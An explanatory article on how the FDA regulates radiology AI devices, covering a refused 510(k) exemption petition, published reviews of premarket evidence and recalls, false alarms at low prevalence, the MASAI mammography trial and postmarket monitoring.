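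On 1 April 2026, the FDA refused a 510(k) exemption for radiology AI. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency reasoned that clearance of one product doesn't show that the company can develop the next one well. Over several years, it had put every 510(k) application under one of the relevant product codes on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the applicants already had a similar product on the market.

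Harrison.ai takes the same figure as a sign that the FDA's expectations are unreasonable. The figure alone can't establish whether the holds protected patients by exposing weak devices or only delayed access by adding paperwork. The FDA could help settle this by publishing what changed between the first application and clearance. Harrison.ai also wants the agency to track how often companies remove findings from a product to get it cleared.

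The petition argued that radiologists would readily notice if a product's performance changed, because they look at the same images. The FDA disagreed. A radiologist often cannot tell whether an alarm on a mammogram is correct without a biopsy, and may learn the right diagnosis only after the software has misled someone. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, the agency also concluded that it had no legal power to grant the exemption.

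The company now supports narrower changes. It wants the FDA to accept tests of the software alone as the main evidence, instead of reader studies with radiologists. It also wants the agency to accept more foreign data and to count radiologists' time savings as a clinical benefit.

### What authorised devices disclose

Several reviews have examined the public summaries of authorised AI devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers study designs, safety reports and recalls. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) focuses on clinical studies. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) covers only radiology. Lunde searched for registered trials.

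| Review | Devices | With a prospective study |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691, up to July 2023 | 53 (8%) |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 717 in radiology, up to June 2024 | 33 (5%) |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903, up to August 2024 | 53 (6%) |
| Lunde | 1,357, up to December 2025 | 34 with a registered trial (2.5%) |

Most of the other tests with known timing used stored data. In Lin and colleagues' review, only 18% of summaries gave the number of test sites, and the median among those was four. Fewer than half gave a sample size, and the median among those was 300. If about half the patients have the disease, a test of that size can estimate overall sensitivity fairly well, but it usually can't do so for a small ethnic group.

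Few summaries include any information about patient subgroups. Windecker and colleagues found a clinical performance study for 505 of the 903 devices they examined. Of those studies, 29% reported on men and women separately and 23% reported on age groups. Lin and colleagues found that 19% of devices cleared from 2021 onwards had some assessment of demographic bias, up from 2.5% of those cleared earlier.

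Of the 1,357 devices Lunde studied, three had a trial whose main endpoint was a patient outcome, such as death, serious illness or ability to function. This count, which critics cite, covers only trials the public can find. Lunde found registered trials for only 3 of 1,059 radiology devices, while Sivakumar and colleagues found prospective tests for 33 of 717. Most of the companies' prospective testing therefore does not appear in trial registers. FDA reviewers also see confidential data, and a trial of patient outcomes would make little sense for the many devices that are scanners or image-processing tools.

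The reviews do support a narrower complaint, that hospitals usually can't tell from the public summary whether a classifier was tested on patients like theirs. Few radiology devices seem to need the costly reader studies that Harrison.ai complained about, since a test involving a human user was reported for only 8% of them. The burden may still be heavy for the detection and diagnosis software that the petition covered.

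### Do untested devices cause more recalls?

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 devices, some of them several times. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), as expected if weak premarket tests let bad products through. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices.

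Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar gap in the raw figures. Companies had recalled 7.8% of devices that had no clinical study and 2.6% of those that had one. But most of the gap disappeared once they allowed for other differences. They estimated that a typical radiology product with no reported safety problems had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study and a 3.7% chance if it had one. Both estimates are very uncertain, with ranges of 1.6% to 16.8% and 1.2% to 12.7% respectively.

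Hardware probably explains part of the difference. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, but 2.1% of those that were software alone. A company can recall a scanner for a faulty lock or excessive noise, which no study of its image classifier would have revealed. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty, but not for hardware.

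Recalls are also a poor measure of ordinary misclassification, because a company has no reason to recall a classifier that misses 13% of diseased patients if its label gives that rate. Lee and colleagues attributed 109 of their 182 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, but that category is broad. Lin and colleagues give examples of why companies recalled 40 devices, including reversed images and scans from the wrong patient. Low software sensitivity is the example for only one device.

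### Why adverse-event reports rarely show misclassification

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines 943 reports that the FDA received about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Of these, 594 were about blood glucose monitors or machines that identify microbes, neither of which classifies medical images.

Harrison.ai's petition covered six FDA product codes for radiology software, and only one of them appears in Babic and colleagues' table, with two reports. Software of this kind must have made more than two mistakes in those years, because at a sensitivity of 90%, a program that read the scans of 1,000 diseased patients would have missed the disease in about 100 of them.

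Many of these errors are never reported to the FDA because nobody discovers them, or because a doctor corrects them before they do harm. Others do not look like malfunctions. A program that gives a healthy patient an 80% probability of disease may be working properly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If only 30 of 100 patients given that probability are ill, the program overestimates the risk, but no report about a single patient would reveal this. Doctors who find a program useless may also ignore it instead of reporting it.

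The reports that do arrive are hard to interpret. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 73% did not state whether the person reporting it was a health professional. Two reports involved deaths, but both indicated that the device was not to blame. In another case, a heart scan analysis wrongly gave a patient a negative result, and the company traced the mistake to a human analyst. The reports also cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how often each device was used. A lack of reports is therefore no evidence that a classifier is accurate, and a large number may only mean that the company is careful about reporting.

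### The same kind of software at different hospitals

Researchers can measure errors directly by running a classifier on a hospital's scans and comparing its answers with those of radiologists. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) reviews such studies of software that detects bleeding in head CT scans. Twelve studies of commercial systems reported both sensitivity, which ranged from 84% to 98.5%, and specificity, which ranged from 82.2% to 100%. The pooled estimates were 89.9% for sensitivity and 95.1% for specificity.

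The studies used different products and patients, so these ranges do not show how much any one product varies. But Alhasan and colleagues also estimate that sensitivity was 7–8% lower in clinical use than on benchmark datasets. A program that detected 95 out of 100 bleeds on a benchmark would miss about seven more out of 100 in a hospital.

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six studies that tested models on both familiar and new data. All six models did worse on the new data, but the size of the drop varied widely. One model's accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1% across hospitals. Another model's sensitivity barely changed in a group of older trauma patients (from 85% to 86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. The original test had predicted its rate of missed cases well, but false alarms among patients without the condition were five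 times as common as expected.

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites another review in which almost a quarter of studies found a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither review was limited to authorised products, which may show smaller drops because the FDA wants manufacturers to test at several sites that supplied no training data.

Even independent tests seldom show which groups of patients a product works poorly for. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* found 545 validation studies of commercial radiology products, of which only 77 reported both the size of a demographic group and the product's results for that group.

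### How scanners and patients change the error rate

If a new scanner produces grainier images, a classifier's scores may shift while its cut-off stays the same. Higher scores would cause more false alarms and fewer misses, and lower scores would do the opposite. If scores rose, a hospital that measured only sensitivity could mistake the scanner problem for an improvement.

The choice of cut-off also makes it risky to assume that one product will behave like another. According to *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*, one triage program had a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 67.4%. Another, tested in primary care, had a sensitivity of 47.0% and a specificity of 92.0%.

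The mix of patients can change sensitivity even if the software and scanner stay the same. Alhasan and colleagues reported that commercial systems detected 94.8% of bleeds within the brain tissue but only 83.5% of subdural bleeds, which lie between the brain and the skull. Suppose each patient has one of these two types. At a hospital where 80% of bleeds are within the tissue, overall sensitivity would be 0.8 × 94.8% + 0.2 × 83.5% = 92.5%. At a hospital where 80% are subdural, it would be 85.8%. Predicting both results correctly from a premarket test would require separate sensitivity figures for the two types.

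### Why false alarms take over when disease is rare

Prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, affects how far a doctor can trust an alarm. If π is the prevalence, the share of alarms that are false is

(1 − specificity) × (1 − π) / [(1 − specificity) × (1 − π) + sensitivity × π].

Suppose a program for head CT scans has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% at every hospital. The table shows the results when hospitals with different prevalences each run it on 10,000 scans.

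| Scans with bleeding | Bleeds detected | Bleeds missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 200 | 400 | 18% |
| 5% | 450 | 50 | 475 | 51% |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 85% |
| 0.2% | 18 | 2 | 499 | 97% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because most patients are healthy in every row. The number of true alarms falls as the disease becomes rarer, so a larger share of the alarms are false. When 20% of patients have a bleed, a radiologist who gets an alarm will usually find one. At 0.2%, about 28 of every 29 alarms are false, and a radiologist may start to ignore all of them.

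Negative results become more reliable as prevalence falls. About one negative result in 39 is wrong at 20% prevalence, compared with about one in 940 at 1%.

Test sets often contain a much higher proportion of disease than a clinic sees, because manufacturers would otherwise need thousands of scans to get enough positive cases. In Aidoc's test of its rib fracture software, a third of the scans were positive and only 10 of 109 alarms (9%) were false. If 2% of a hospital's scans were positive, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 72% of its alarms false. The test would still have predicted sensitivity and specificity correctly, but not the share of alarms that were false.

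### What a randomised trial adds

What happens to patients depends on more than the software's own error rate, because doctors may correct its mistakes or copy them. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden measured the combined effect of software and radiologists. It randomly assigned women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by a program called Transpara. The program gave each mammogram a risk score and helped the radiologists with their decisions. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

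*Augmentation or erosion?* gives the interim results for the first 80,033 women. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (P = .052). The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises later results, in which screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 5.0 without it, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do with the software. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which are found between a negative screening and the next appointment, are better evidence of what screening missed, and they were 12% less common in the software group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial required only that the software group not do meaningfully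 worse.

The trial shows that a program with many known errors can still improve screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the same version, 1.7, on Norwegian mammograms. That version gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of the interval cancers.

The Norwegian study also shows how a premarket test can mislead. A newer version of the program, 2.1, gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 44.5% of the interval cancers. A company that tested both versions only on cancers radiologists had already found would have reported a clear improvement, even though the new version was no better at flagging the cancers radiologists had missed.

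MASAI's results may not hold in every screening programme. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the software would replace less work there and might have a different effect on detection. The trial also tested an old version of the software, and its results do not show whether fewer women died.

Trials of this kind have to be very large. Lunde's proposed minimum of 2,000 patients would be far too small for breast screening, because at five cancers per 1,000 women the trial would include only about ten cancers. Lunde's census seems to have missed MASAI, a Swedish trial of Transpara, even though the FDA has authorised Transpara. The census lists no trial confined to a single country outside the United States, although Lunde could not establish where one trial took place. Lunde found trials through links in FDA summaries, and a foreign trial that began after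 clearance would not normally appear in those summaries.

### Monitoring after sale

Even a good trial's results can go out of date as patients and scanners change. Babic and colleagues call this kind of change covariate shift. They also describe concept drift, in which the relationship between the image and the correct answer changes, for example because doctors redefine which small spots on a scan count as disease. Neither change is an adverse event that a hospital would report to the FDA.

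The FDA's 2025 draft guidance advises that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", as *From Bench to Bedside* notes. In September 2025 the agency also asked the public how to measure AI devices' real-world performance and what should trigger a response when it declines. The agency returned to the subject in its August 2026 discussion paper, but only for generative devices.

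How well monitoring works depends on whether someone checks the software's answers. The hospital in the table where 5% of scans show bleeding can expect 925 alarms a year from 10,000 scans. If the program's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the expected number would fall only to 875, which is within normal chance variation. Counting alarms would probably not reveal that the program was missing twice as many bleeds.

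If radiologists read every scan, the hospital can compare the software's answers with their reports. In three months, the radiologists would find about 125 bleeds. The software should flag about 112 of these at its old sensitivity and 100 at the new one, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The comparison leaves out bleeds that both the radiologist and the software missed, and it works best if radiologists form their opinion before seeing the software's answer.

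Software that works without a doctor is much harder to monitor. If its error rates matched those in the IDx-DR trial and one patient in ten had the disease, a clinic would have to send about 63 patients with negative results to an eye specialist to find one missed case. Most of the software covered by Harrison.ai's petition avoids this problem because a radiologist also reads every image, but the FDA objected that it could not assess each company's monitoring plan under the petition.

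The ACR is planning an accreditation programme under which radiology practices would monitor AI at their own sites. A large hospital may manage this, but a small one might see too few bleeds in a year to notice a decline in the AI's performance, and would need to pool its data with other hospitals. Babic and colleagues would give manufacturers more of the work by requiring them to report quarterly on important changes in a device's training data, performance and places of use.

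Lee and colleagues suggest time-limited clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data. This would let a product like Harrison.ai's reach hospitals sooner and give the company a strong reason to run the studies that Lunde wants. The FDA would have to decide in advance what data would be good enough and be willing to withdraw a popular product if the data never came. Some patients would still rely on the software before anyone knew how often it was wrong in ordinary use.
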